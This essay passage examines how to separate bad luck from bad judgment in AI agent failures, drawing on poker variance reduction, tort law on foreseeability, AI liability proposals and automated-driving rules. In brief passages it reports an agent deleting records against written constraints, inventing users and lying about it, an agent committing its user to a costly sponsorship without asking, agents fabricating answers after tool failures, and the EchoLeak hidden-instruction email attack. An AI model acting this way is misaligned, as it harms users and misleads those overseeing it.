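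Counterfactual credit assignment helped when rewards were noisier. In one task, an agent has to pick up a key, collect apples in a second room, and then open a door for a reward of 1. The apples are randomly worth either 1 or 10 each, and this variation hides the small benefit of the key. A standard learning method needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, but counterfactual credit assignment learned the task much sooner.

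*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a simulator instead of a learned summary. The method replays a run with some actions replaced by those of a comparison policy, and reuses the recorded random events wherever the replay reaches the same state and action. Each action's credit is its Shapley value, calculated over combinations of replaced actions. In the paper's simplest example, the return is 100 times a coin flip plus 1 if the agent picks the right action. The coin accounts for nearly all the variation in the return. If both versions of the run use the same flip, the flip cancels out and the action's effect is exactly 1.

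Their main test has 100 steps. The first action takes the agent to one of two branches:

- On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0.
- On the luck branch, a fair coin decides, and nothing the agent does afterwards matters.

An agent should therefore choose the skill branch and get the last action right. Without extra noise, several older methods learned this at least as well as the new one. With random noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, the new method beat all ten other methods, including counterfactual credit assignment, and two standard methods failed altogether.

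Li, Lee and Bareinboim also criticise the ordinary advantage. If the comparison policy acts at random, both branches give an average reward of 0.5, so choosing the skill branch has an advantage of zero. Their method gives that choice more credit in a run where the agent later earned the reward. I don't think this counts against the advantage as a measure of the decision, since a random player has no reason to prefer the skill branch. If the comparison policy is the best one instead, the advantage of choosing the luck branch is −0.5, which is correct.

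The credit given to an agent's own actions also depends on which player the agent is compared with. In a small maze, an agent takes 13 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Nearly every step gets similar credit when the agent is compared with a random player, but the steps after the door get almost none when it is compared with a player that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, because that player would have taken them anyway. The method also requires a simulator and assumes that the random events at different steps are independent. An unrecorded cause that disrupts several steps would violate that assumption.

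For language-model agents, part of the luck comes from the model itself. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, study agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search tool always gives the same reply to the same query, so the only randomness is in the words the model samples. They rerun an episode with a different query but the same random numbers for everything afterwards, which removes the luck of the agent's own later choices. With this method, a good decision counted as bad, or the reverse, in 6.9% of cases, compared with 21.7% when the reruns used fresh random numbers. The study doesn't cover strikes or outages, because its environment has none.

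### Taking the cards out of poker results

Poker players, like the investigator, have trouble telling bad luck from bad play, because a good player can lose for a long time. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than nine big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). Professionals consider that margin huge, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

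Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, introduced a way to get an answer from fewer hands. For every chance event, the method adds a correction to the chips won:

correction = average value before the event − value after it

The correction is nature's advantage with the sign reversed. Suppose a player's position is worth 2 chips on average before the dealer turns a card and 10 afterwards. The card raised the position's value by 8 chips, so the correction is −8. If the player goes on to win 12 chips, the adjusted result is 4.

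Good poker players also randomise, for example by bluffing some of the time. AIVAT applies the same correction to the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows, and averages over the other cards that player could have held. The values are estimates, but Burch and colleagues prove that the corrections average zero however poor the estimates are, as long as the odds used for each card and each randomised choice are the true ones. Bad estimates leave more noise in the result but don't favour either player.

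In no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of the result from 26.0 chips per hand to 8.1, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. In a much smaller game with nearly perfect value estimates, it removed 99.8% of the standard deviation.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) used AIVAT to score language models that each played 5,000 hands against a superhuman poker program. It reports results in big blinds per hundred hands.

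| Model | Chips won or lost | After AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 |

Two of the models finished ahead of a much stronger opponent, while the model with the best adjusted score lost chips. Someone who judged the models by chip counts alone would have praised the wrong ones.

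The reduction in variance depends on the setting. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a roughly thirtyfold reduction, which made 5,000 hands as informative as 150,000 unadjusted ones. Playing 150,000 hands would have cost $10,500 to $45,000 for each model configuration. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) found a median 54-fold reduction across 15 configurations of language-model agents and 71,439 hands. They also show that an evaluator can keep improving the value estimates during a match, as long as the estimates for each hand use only earlier hands.

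The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that nobody chose the value estimates to fit the cards. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) violated this assumption by fitting the estimates after seeing the results of 10,000 published hands played by the program Pluribus and a group of professionals. One set of estimates made all 14 players big winners, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. With other sets, they could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance that each player had won, and also that the same player had lost. They therefore advise evaluators to fix the estimates before looking at the data.

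They also propose giving less weight to hands whose values are uncertain, and report that this cuts the number of hands needed by 43% compared with their own unweighted estimates. Those estimates were noisier than the plain chip counts, and the reduction relative to the chip counts is closer to a quarter. The weighting can also introduce some bias.

### When nobody knows the odds

Poker is an unusually favourable case because the deck is known, and so are the odds of each card. The evaluator can therefore get the values wrong and still be right on average. For a deployed agent, nobody knows the odds that a port will close or an API will change overnight. If the evaluator uses the wrong odds, the luck terms no longer average zero, and more data won't correct the error.

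The values also matter more because an investigator wants to grade one decision, not a player's average over thousands of hands. Suppose the shop's two suppliers use the same port, so the chance that both miss is 3% instead of 0.5%. Ordering from two then costs 1,120 on average, 20 more than ordering from one. That makes the agent's choice the better one, and its misjudgment of 80 disappears. The verdict changes once the chance that both miss passes 2.5%, and few investigators could estimate that chance so precisely.

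Checking the sum would not reveal the mistake, because the values between the start and the end of a run cancel whatever they are. The three parts would add up to 4,900 even if the investigator had made those values up, so the correct total is not evidence that the split is right.

An event missing from the model has no probability and leads to a state with no value, so its luck term is undefined. The investigator has to add the event afterwards, and the result depends on the probability they give it. If the model contains no missed deliveries and the investigator gives the strike a probability of zero, ordering from one supplier looks like the best choice at a cost of 900, the misjudgment is zero, and luck accounts for 4,000. If the investigator treats the strike as certain because it happened, ordering from two suppliers would have cost 1,400 on average, the misjudgment is 3,500, and luck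 accounts for nothing. If investigators fixed the probabilities before studying the outcome, as Kim and Sandholm recommend for value estimates, they at least could not choose between these results to suit a conclusion.

When events are frequent, people can learn the odds. Pan and Schölkopf trained a neural network over ten million frames of play to estimate them in small arcade games. In games with randomness, agents that accounted for luck learned better than agents that ignored it. In games without randomness, accounting for luck made no difference. A company could count how often a payment service times out and get a usable estimate of how likely that fault is. It can't do this for an event that has never happened, so the method is least reliable for shocks, where an investigator most needs it. Estimating values is also difficult because models that predict the return are hard to train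 when the state is a long text, as Surio and colleagues note.

An investigator with many runs can check the probabilities by averaging the luck terms. If the probabilities are right, the average should be about zero, so a long streak of "bad luck" suggests that the model is wrong. Suppose someone scores the shop's orders at a 5% risk even when a strike notice is up. The bad luck would average 1,400 per order, and the error would probably show within about ten orders. If the true risk were 6% instead of 5%, the average would be only 40, and it would take roughly 2,000 orders to notice. An investigator with a single failure can't do this and has to justify the probabilities in some other way.

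## What does the law count as reasonably foreseeable?

Courts regularly have to decide what someone should have expected without reliable odds, as does an investigator with a single failure. They do this mostly in negligence claims. In the United States, the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused an injury, and that the connection was close enough to count in law, which lawyers call proximate cause. Courts usually test causation in fact by asking whether the injury would have happened but for the breach (the but-for test). Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that American state courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate cause.

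### Duty, breach and the reach of liability

In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, the best-known case on duty, two guards helped a man onto a moving train, and a small package wrapped in newspaper fell from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock knocked over scales at the far end of the platform, injuring Helen Palsgraf. Cardozo (1928) held that the railway was not liable to her, because nothing about the package suggested danger to someone standing so far away. He wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed". Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large, and that proximate cause should limit liability.

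American courts still disagree about whether foreseeability belongs in the duty stage. Abungu reports that Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it, while most states keep it. The choice matters because a judge decides whether there was a duty and can end the case there, whereas a jury usually decides the other two questions.

At the breach stage, the jury asks whether the defendant took the care a reasonable person would have taken, given what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. This is an ex ante standard, although jurors already know the outcome when they apply it. Abungu repeats an example from law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages, but they are equally negligent because they created the same risks.

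A risk can be foreseeable and still not call for a precaution. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck a woman on the road outside. Balls had reached the road perhaps six times in about thirty years. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the club could have foreseen such an accident but had not been negligent, because a reasonable person could ignore so small a risk. Similarly, if an agent picks the more reliable of two tools and that tool fails, the failure is neither an unforeseeable shock nor a misjudgment by the agent.

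Proximate cause limits how far liability extends once somebody has been careless. Under *Polemis*, an English decision of 1921, a careless person had to pay for all the direct consequences, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, rejected that rule after a fire in Sydney harbour. A ship called the *Wagon Mound* had spilled furnace oil, which later caught fire and damaged a wharf. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd*, Simonds (1961) held that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen", and so rejected the wharf owner's negligence claim for the fire. The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, but that did not make the defendant liable for the fire.

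The fire also reached ships at the wharf. Their owners sued the same defendant and won in nuisance, to which the court applied the same test of foreseeability. The fire started when molten metal fell into the water and ignited floating cotton waste (Casebriefs, *Overseas Tankship Ltd. v. Miller Steamship Co.*). This time the court found on the evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have known the oil could catch fire, though only in rare circumstances. Reid (1966), in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty*, held that a reasonable person neglects even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it, and nobody had a good reason to let oil run into the harbour.

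The Privy Council decided both cases and reached opposite results about the same fire because the evidence of what a careful engineer would have known was different in each. The wharf owner had little reason to argue that the fire was foreseeable, since its own workers had been welding nearby. Two inquiries into the same agent failure can also reach different results if the developer supplies the evidence in one and the customer in the other.

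### Weighing a precaution against the risk

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the breach test as a formula, in a case about a barge that had broken loose with nobody aboard. Jaeger (2025), in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, gives its usual form. Failing to take a precaution is unreasonable if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the increase in the probability of harm without it, and L is the expected cost of the harm if it occurs.

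In the shop's case, the precaution is ordering from a second supplier.

| | No strike notice | Strike notice public |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of the precaution (B) | 100 | 100 |
| Reduction in the chance of running out of stock (P) | 4.5 points | 36 points |
| Loss if the shop runs out (L) | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Expected saving (P × L) | 180 | 1,440 |

Ordering from one supplier fails the test by 80 without a notice and by 1,340 with a notice. The comparison with the best policy gave the same amounts for misjudgment, because both methods compare the average costs of the two choices.

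The formula therefore has the same weakness when the odds are uncertain, and without a notice a fairly small error can reverse the result. With a notice, the result would reverse only if the estimated reduction in risk were more than fourteen times too high, so a court that distrusts the exact figures can still be confident about the second column.

The formula also helps decide whether the agent should have looked for the notice, because looking is itself a precaution. Suppose an agent orders from one supplier unless it finds a warning, and reading the port's announcements costs 1 per order. When a notice is up, finding it lets the agent switch to two suppliers and save 1,340 on average, so reading the announcements is worthwhile if a notice is up for more than one order in 1,340. Searching all the world's news for anything that might delay a delivery would cost much more and might well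 fail the test.

The main philosophical objection to comparing costs in this way comes from the Kantian tradition. Jaeger explains that Kantians treat everyone as free and equal, and object to imposing significant risks on others without their consent. On the strictest version, the cost of the precaution is irrelevant. Under the Hand formula, by contrast, a company could justify endangering a stranger if the precaution would cost the company more than the stranger would lose on average.

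In *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid said that the difficulty of taking precautions should not count, and that people should not play cricket on a ground if doing so created a substantial risk. But later, in the second *Wagon Mound* case, he weighed the risk against the difficulty of removing it.

Jaeger tested which view is closer to ordinary people's judgments. In five experiments, 1,046 participants read simple negligence cases that described B, P and L in plain language. They judged the defendant's conduct more unreasonable when the precaution was worth its cost, as the formula predicts. But they also judged it more unreasonable when the risk was higher, particularly the probability of harm, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. This effect persisted even when Jaeger told participants what a cost-benefit analysis recommended. Jurors in a real case seldom get such clear figures,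 so the experiments are better evidence of how people weigh the figures than of how they estimate them.

The Kantian objection is stronger when an agent deletes files on a shared server to make room for its operator's work than in the shop's case, where the shop both saves the 100 and bears the risk. The formula adds up everyone's costs regardless of who bears them, so an investigator who uses it should also record who was exposed to the risk and whether they had agreed to it.

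### How precisely must anyone have foreseen the harm?

Whether an event is foreseeable depends on how someone describes it. One example is the Replit agent's deletion of an investor's records.

| Description | Could the developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| Software causes a loss | Yes, but that is true of all software |
| An agent with write access destroys data | Yes |
| An agent destroys data despite its user's written constraints | Probably |
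| On the ninth day of a project, an agent deletes 1,206 executives' records and invents four thousand users | No |

All four descriptions fit the same event, but the test excludes nothing under the first and excuses almost everyone under the last. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasise the particular chain of events.

Courts usually ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen how it came about. The leading British case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion, and the boy fell in and was badly burned. The House of Lords held that it was enough that a child could foreseeably burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion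 was unforeseeable. Cardozo had already accepted in *Palsgraf* that a defendant need not have had notice of the particular way an accident would occur.

One reason for this rule is that a single precaution often prevents many versions of an accident. A watchman at the manhole would have kept the boy away from both the flame and the explosion. Similarly, an agent without write access cannot delete a database, whether it misreads an instruction or follows instructions on a malicious web page.

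Another reason is that almost any accident looks improbable when described in enough detail. An Australian judge said of the events that led to the harbour fire that "improbability was heaped upon improbability". If liability required foreseeing the whole chain, hardly anyone would be liable. People can also work out in advance what to guard against under a rule about types, but not under a rule about one exact sequence.

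The rule still lets courts decide how broadly to define a type of harm. In *Hughes*, the judges treated burns from a flame and burns from an explosion as one type. In the first *Wagon Mound* case, the judges treated fire and fouling as different types, although the same oil caused both. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. A splash was foreseeable, but the English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected the claim. That decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*.

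An investigator can reasonably describe the event at the level of detail at which the precaution works. If the question is whether someone should have withheld write access, "an agent destroys data" is specific enough. If the question is whether someone should have filtered hidden instructions out of emails, the description has to mention those instructions.

Under this approach, the shop's missed deliveries were foreseeable even without a notice, although this strike was not. A second supplier protects the shop against most of the reasons the first might fail to deliver, including a fire or a bankruptcy. The notice mainly affects how much precaution was worthwhile. An investigator who asks only whether anyone could have foreseen the strike may classify the whole loss as a shock, even though ordinary care would probably have prevented it.

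### When something else intervenes

When an outside event comes between a careless act and the harm, lawyers call it an intervening cause. If it relieves the careless person of liability, it is also a superseding cause. Courts often use foreseeability to decide whether an intervening cause is superseding. Simonds held that a person should not escape liability, however indirect the damage, if he could reasonably have foreseen the events that led to it.

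Simonds discusses *Sharp v Powell* (1872), in which a man's servant washed a van in the street during a severe frost. The water ran towards a drain about 25 yards away that was blocked by ice, so it spread across the road and froze, and a horse slipped on it and broke a leg. The man was not liable, because there was no evidence that he knew about the blocked drain. The judge added that the result would be different for someone who "knows or has reasonable means of knowing" that an existing condition is likely to intervene. The unopened strike notice fits that description closely, since anyone who could read the port's announcements had reasonable means of knowing about the strike.

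A defendant can be liable even when the harm results from an unusual sequence of events. Abungu cites a New York case from 1938 in which a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone. The stone fell later, while people were removing the taxi, and killed a bystander. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

A third party's deliberate crime is more likely to be a superseding cause, because people can usually assume that others will obey the law. The main exception is a crime that the defendant should have guarded against. A company that lets an assistant read emails from strangers can expect some to contain hidden instructions, like those in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker's crime would therefore probably not excuse the company for leaving out a filter.

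A developer might also argue that the agent's own decision was the superseding cause. Abungu describes work by Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, who think an AI system's unforeseeable actions will often break the link between a human error and the harm. California partly blocks this argument. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that the state's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that the harm was not foreseeable.

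### Proposals for harm caused by AI agents

Herbosch argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that courts can handle such cases with modest changes to existing law. Negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, so developers cannot excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have predicted a particular output. They know that agents make errors, and they can usually foresee the results, such as a wrong diagnosis or a collision. Herbosch expects developers to build reliable software and warn deployers about its limits.

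Herbosch asks whether it was reasonable for the deployer to rely on the agent. Deployers should choose an agent that suits the task and supervise it. As a rough limit under the Hand formula, relying on the agent may be acceptable if the burden of more training or supervision would outweigh the benefit. Herbosch would relax the standard slightly for people who supervise repetitive tasks, because humans cannot stay attentive indefinitely and become less vigilant if they have to dismiss warnings all day.

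Herbosch's argument depends on current systems being limited to specific tasks, and he accepts that more general ones could cause harm of an unforeseeable category. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) describes foundation models, the large models behind most current agents, as already among the most general-purpose technologies ever devised. They are used for programming, research assistance and customer service. Many of the harms they might cause still belong to obvious categories, such as lost data or unauthorised spending. But the developer of a model that can do almost any office job has many more harms to consider than the maker of a system that reads medical scans.

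Abungu worries that some claims will never reach a jury. Courts in states such as New York examine the detailed facts when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty, so a developer may win early by arguing that nobody could have anticipated the precise failure. In Abungu's example, a hospital's agent wrongly lowers a heart patient's priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer says the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data.

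Under Abungu's proposal, a judge would ask only whether someone had suffered a personal injury through the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent. If so, the developer would owe that person a duty of care. A jury would then decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote.

Abungu justifies this by arguing that unpredictability results from what he calls abstraction choices. Developers give up predictability for better performance when they choose complex neural networks and leave decisions to them, so he argues that they shouldn't be able to use that unpredictability as a defence. One could reply that nobody knows how to build an equally capable agent that is easy to predict. Abungu himself says that the alternatives he mentions, such as simple decision trees, are less accurate or harder to scale.

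But a developer who can't make an agent predictable can still decide where to release it and what to let it do, so a weaker form of the argument still holds. The proposal is also modest, because it gets injured people a hearing without guaranteeing that they win. It covers only personal injury, so it would not help the shop or the Replit investor.

Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to some of the cases that Abungu leaves out. The duty would cover economic or emotional harm if a model behaved in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Inventing records and lying about a deletion might qualify, but ordering from one supplier would not. Ramakrishnan would also add a malfunction rule that lets a plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something resembling an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations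 of safety. The rule would help plaintiffs who cannot find out how the developer trained and tested the model.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, under which a developer must pay for harm even if it was careful, partly because negligence better accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. But he expects the threat of liability for negligence to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks.

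Rane makes a similar complaint in *The Foreseeability Paradox*. People cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, because it differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. Developers could foresee more of it by testing their systems, but they currently have the least incentive to do so.

Courts consider what defendants should have known as well as what they knew, so in principle the law already deals with deliberate ignorance. But someone has to show what a proper test would have revealed, and the developer is usually in the best position to run that test. Rane therefore wants regulators to require testing and publication of the results, so that courts could judge each party by how responsibly it acted on what was known about the system. Ramakrishnan also concludes that the government needs to regulate advanced AI development before harm occurs.

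Yao focuses more on how to divide fault when several people contributed to the harm. He accepts that a general kind of foreseeability can establish a duty, but objects that it doesn't show how much of the harm is due to the user and how much to the developer. He proposes looking at how the person and the agent worked together.

| How they worked | Rules that courts could use |
|---|---|
| The person controlled each step and used the AI as a tool | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings |
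| The person and the agent planned the work together | Rules on independent contractors and professional advice |
| The agent departed from the plan without checking | Rules on employees who depart from their duties, and strict product liability |

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept. The developer could have foreseen that an agent might overspend, but that doesn't show whether the man had authorised the payment. Yao would use the log to find out whether the man had agreed to a major sponsorship or the agent had committed him to one without asking.

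This approach is better at identifying unauthorised actions than unwise ones. If the shop told its agent to keep costs down and let it choose the suppliers, ordering from only one supplier was within the agent's authority but could still have been a misjudgment.

### Europe's defence for undiscoverable defects

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. Herbosch notes that doubts about whether AI systems count as products prompted the EU to revise its old rules, and the new directive expressly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

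One of the manufacturer's defences also depends on foreseeability. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when it released the product or while the product was still under its control. Member states can restrict this defence under certain conditions.

The defence is stricter than an ordinary claim that the harm was unforeseeable, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than what the manufacturer should have known. Accessible research on a defect could defeat the defence even if the manufacturer had never read it. A developer that keeps updating an agent may remain responsible for defects that became discoverable after the agent's release.

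How broadly the defect is described also matters here. Researchers have documented that agents fabricate answers after a tool fails, but perhaps not the particular kind of reply that triggered a fabrication. A court would have to decide whether the defect was the general tendency or the reaction to that kind of reply. The directive would probably not help the shop or the Replit investor, because only individuals can claim compensation and it excludes data used for professional purposes.

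### What an investigator can borrow

A postmortem can apply the breach test to an agent by asking what a careful agent would have known and which precautions the risk justified. A court would not do this, because tort law applies to people and firms. In the shop's case, it might ask whether the developer had tested the agent properly and whether the company running it had given it adequate instructions. An agent's order can therefore be a clear misjudgment even if everyone who built and ran the agent took reasonable care.

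Courts also use negligence law to compensate injured people and deter carelessness, purposes that an investigator does not share. Abungu cites both the seriousness of bodily injury and the need for deterrence in arguing for a broader duty. A category that includes every injury from an agent's malfunction may be a good way to give victims a hearing, but it is no use for deciding which runs to penalise in training, because it covers both agents that ignored a clear warning and agents that had none.

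Another difference is that, as Simonds observed, there can be no liability until the damage has been done. If an agent deletes a folder without checking it and the folder turns out to be empty, nobody has a claim. But the decision was as careless as if the folder had held the only copy of an experiment, and a developer would want to correct it. Andrews's dissent in *Palsgraf* is closer to what an investigator needs. He wrote that someone who drives recklessly down Broadway is negligent whether they hit an approaching car or miss it by an inch.

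The reasonable person standard is the hardest part of the law to apply to AI agents. Jurors can draw on their own experience to judge what a careful driver or shopkeeper would do, but few know how many announcements a careful purchasing agent would read. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that includes checking constraints and keeping a log suitable for an investigation, though he uses it to define the developer's duty of care. To hold the agent itself to such a standard, an investigator would also need evidence of how much checking a competent agent ordinarily does.

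## Can foreseeability be measured against a model of a careful driver?

Regulators of automated cars also need a standard of ordinary care, and have tried to quantify it. In 2021, a United Nations forum approved Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and do all the driving for part of a trip. Such a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation gives no figure for "reasonably foreseeable", but it defines "preventable" by the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver, who takes the place of the law's reasonable person.

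### How common a scenario has to be

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, propose a test for each half of the rule. They count a scenario as reasonably foreseeable if it occurs more often than some threshold rate. To apply this, the analyst

1. lists the types of scenario that can occur where the system will operate, such as a leading car braking,
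2. counts how often each type occurs per hour of real driving, and
3. finds a range of severity wide enough that scenarios outside it occur only at the threshold rate.

The third step solves the equation

scenarios per hour × share of them outside the range = threshold.

The data came from 20 experienced drivers who each drove a 50 km route six times. In 63 hours, a leading car braked 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. If the threshold is one scenario in ten hours, the share outside the range is 0.1/20.6, or about 0.5%.

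De Gelder and Op den Camp estimated the limit on braking in two ways. They smoothed all the observations into a continuous distribution, and they separately fitted a standard curve for extreme values to the hardest tenth.

| Threshold | Hardest foreseeable braking, smoothed data | Hardest foreseeable braking, extreme-value curve |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario in 10 hours | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
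| One scenario in 100 hours | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

At the lower threshold, a leading car that brakes at 5 m/s² is foreseeable by the first method and unforeseeable by the second. Nobody can check which method is right, because, as the two researchers say of a similar disagreement, "there is no objective truth". More data would help, since they estimate that a threshold of one in 100 hours requires roughly 100 hours of driving, and they had 63, all in daylight and good weather.

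They chose both thresholds for illustration and expect that large-scale deployment may need a much lower one. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet a one-in-100-hours scenario 300 times a day. An event that would surprise one driver can be routine for the company that runs the fleet, and the same is true of a company that runs thousands of software agents.

A bigger problem for an investigator is that the method measures how often something happens, whether or not there was a warning. For the shop's port strike, it would give one rate for all days, with and without a notice. An analyst could count the days with a notice separately, just as a traffic analyst could separately count streets near schools at drop-off time. But someone has to decide which circumstances to count separately, and that decision can determine whether an event qualifies as foreseeable.

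### Whether a skilled driver would have avoided it

For the second half of the rule, de Gelder and Op den Camp simulate a driver whose reaction time varies around an average of 0.92 seconds and who can brake at up to 6 m/s². They first estimate how often this driver crashes in each type of scenario. The driver crashes about 8 times in 10,000 when a leading car brakes, 21 times in 10,000 when another car cuts in, and 3 times in a million when approaching a slower vehicle, though the uncertainty in this last estimate is almost as large as the estimate itself.

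They can also test one exact scenario by repeating it between seven and 100 times, until it is clear whether the driver crashes more than half the time. If it does, the collision is not reasonably preventable. For example, if the leading car loses 85% of its speed while decelerating at 5 m/s², the collision is preventable when the cars start at 72 km/h but not at 108 km/h. An automated car that crashed in the 72 km/h case would therefore break the rule if the analyst had smoothed the data, but be excused if the analyst had used the extreme-value curve.

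The two comparisons can disagree, because a system may crash less often than the simulated driver across a type of scenario and still crash in particular cases where the driver would not. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave open whether the public would accept that. Only the test of the exact scenario is relevant to a postmortem of a single crash.

The simulated driver also normally follows 1.2 seconds behind the car in front. A driver who kept a longer gap would presumably avoid some of the collisions that the test classifies as unpreventable.

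A system can also pass or fail partly because of how a tester summarised the traffic. The regulation's tests reduce each scenario to a few numbers. In a cut-in, for example, the other car changes lanes at constant speed. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, checked such simplifications against recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. They simulated each selected manoeuvre as recorded and in simplified form, with four driver models, and shortened the gaps between cars because the recordings contained no collisions. The simplification significantly changed which simulations ended in failure. The size of the effect varied with the scenario, the driver model and the pass mark, and other simplifications came closer to the recordings.

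The driver models are based on different ideas of careful driving. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes two that are included in the regulation, which now covers speeds up to 130 km/h. One reacts to danger after a delay and then brakes hard. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, can brake gently as soon as a safety measure indicates some risk, which is closer to defensive driving.

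The UN forum has since taken a looser approach to fully driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum adopted a new regulation on 24 June 2026. Automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). But a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* explains that the new rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on each manufacturer's own safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the human standard, and no single approach would be presumed better. This would give manufacturers more freedom to choose a reference that suits them.

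### The Santa Monica collision

A crash in California shows how much the comparison with a careful driver depends on its starting point. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The US accident investigators' preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the school and the car. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The car was travelling at 17 mph. She reported minor injuries.

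Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that the claim was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

Waymo didn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON, its model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. NIEON is a demanding reference once a conflict has begun. In an earlier Waymo study of reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona, reported by The Robot Report, NIEON would have prevented 62% of the crashes and Waymo's system 75%. But NIEON mainly models when a human might react to a threat (Waymo, 2026). If the car and the human brake equally hard, at 6 m/s², the difference between 14 and 6 mph comes from starting to brake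 about a third of a second sooner.

NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, instead opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with children around. The regulator also noted a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles.

A rough calculation shows why the two questions can have different answers. When a car brakes steadily over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount. For the Waymo car, that amount was 17² − 6² = 253, so it would have stopped in time if it had braked from the same point at less than about 16 mph (the square root of 253). For the human, the calculation uses the 0.92-second reaction time and 6 m/s² braking of de Gelder and Op den Camp's simulated driver. The distance to the girl is derived from Waymo's figure of 14 mph.

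| Speed when the girl appears | Waymo's car | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | Hits her at 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

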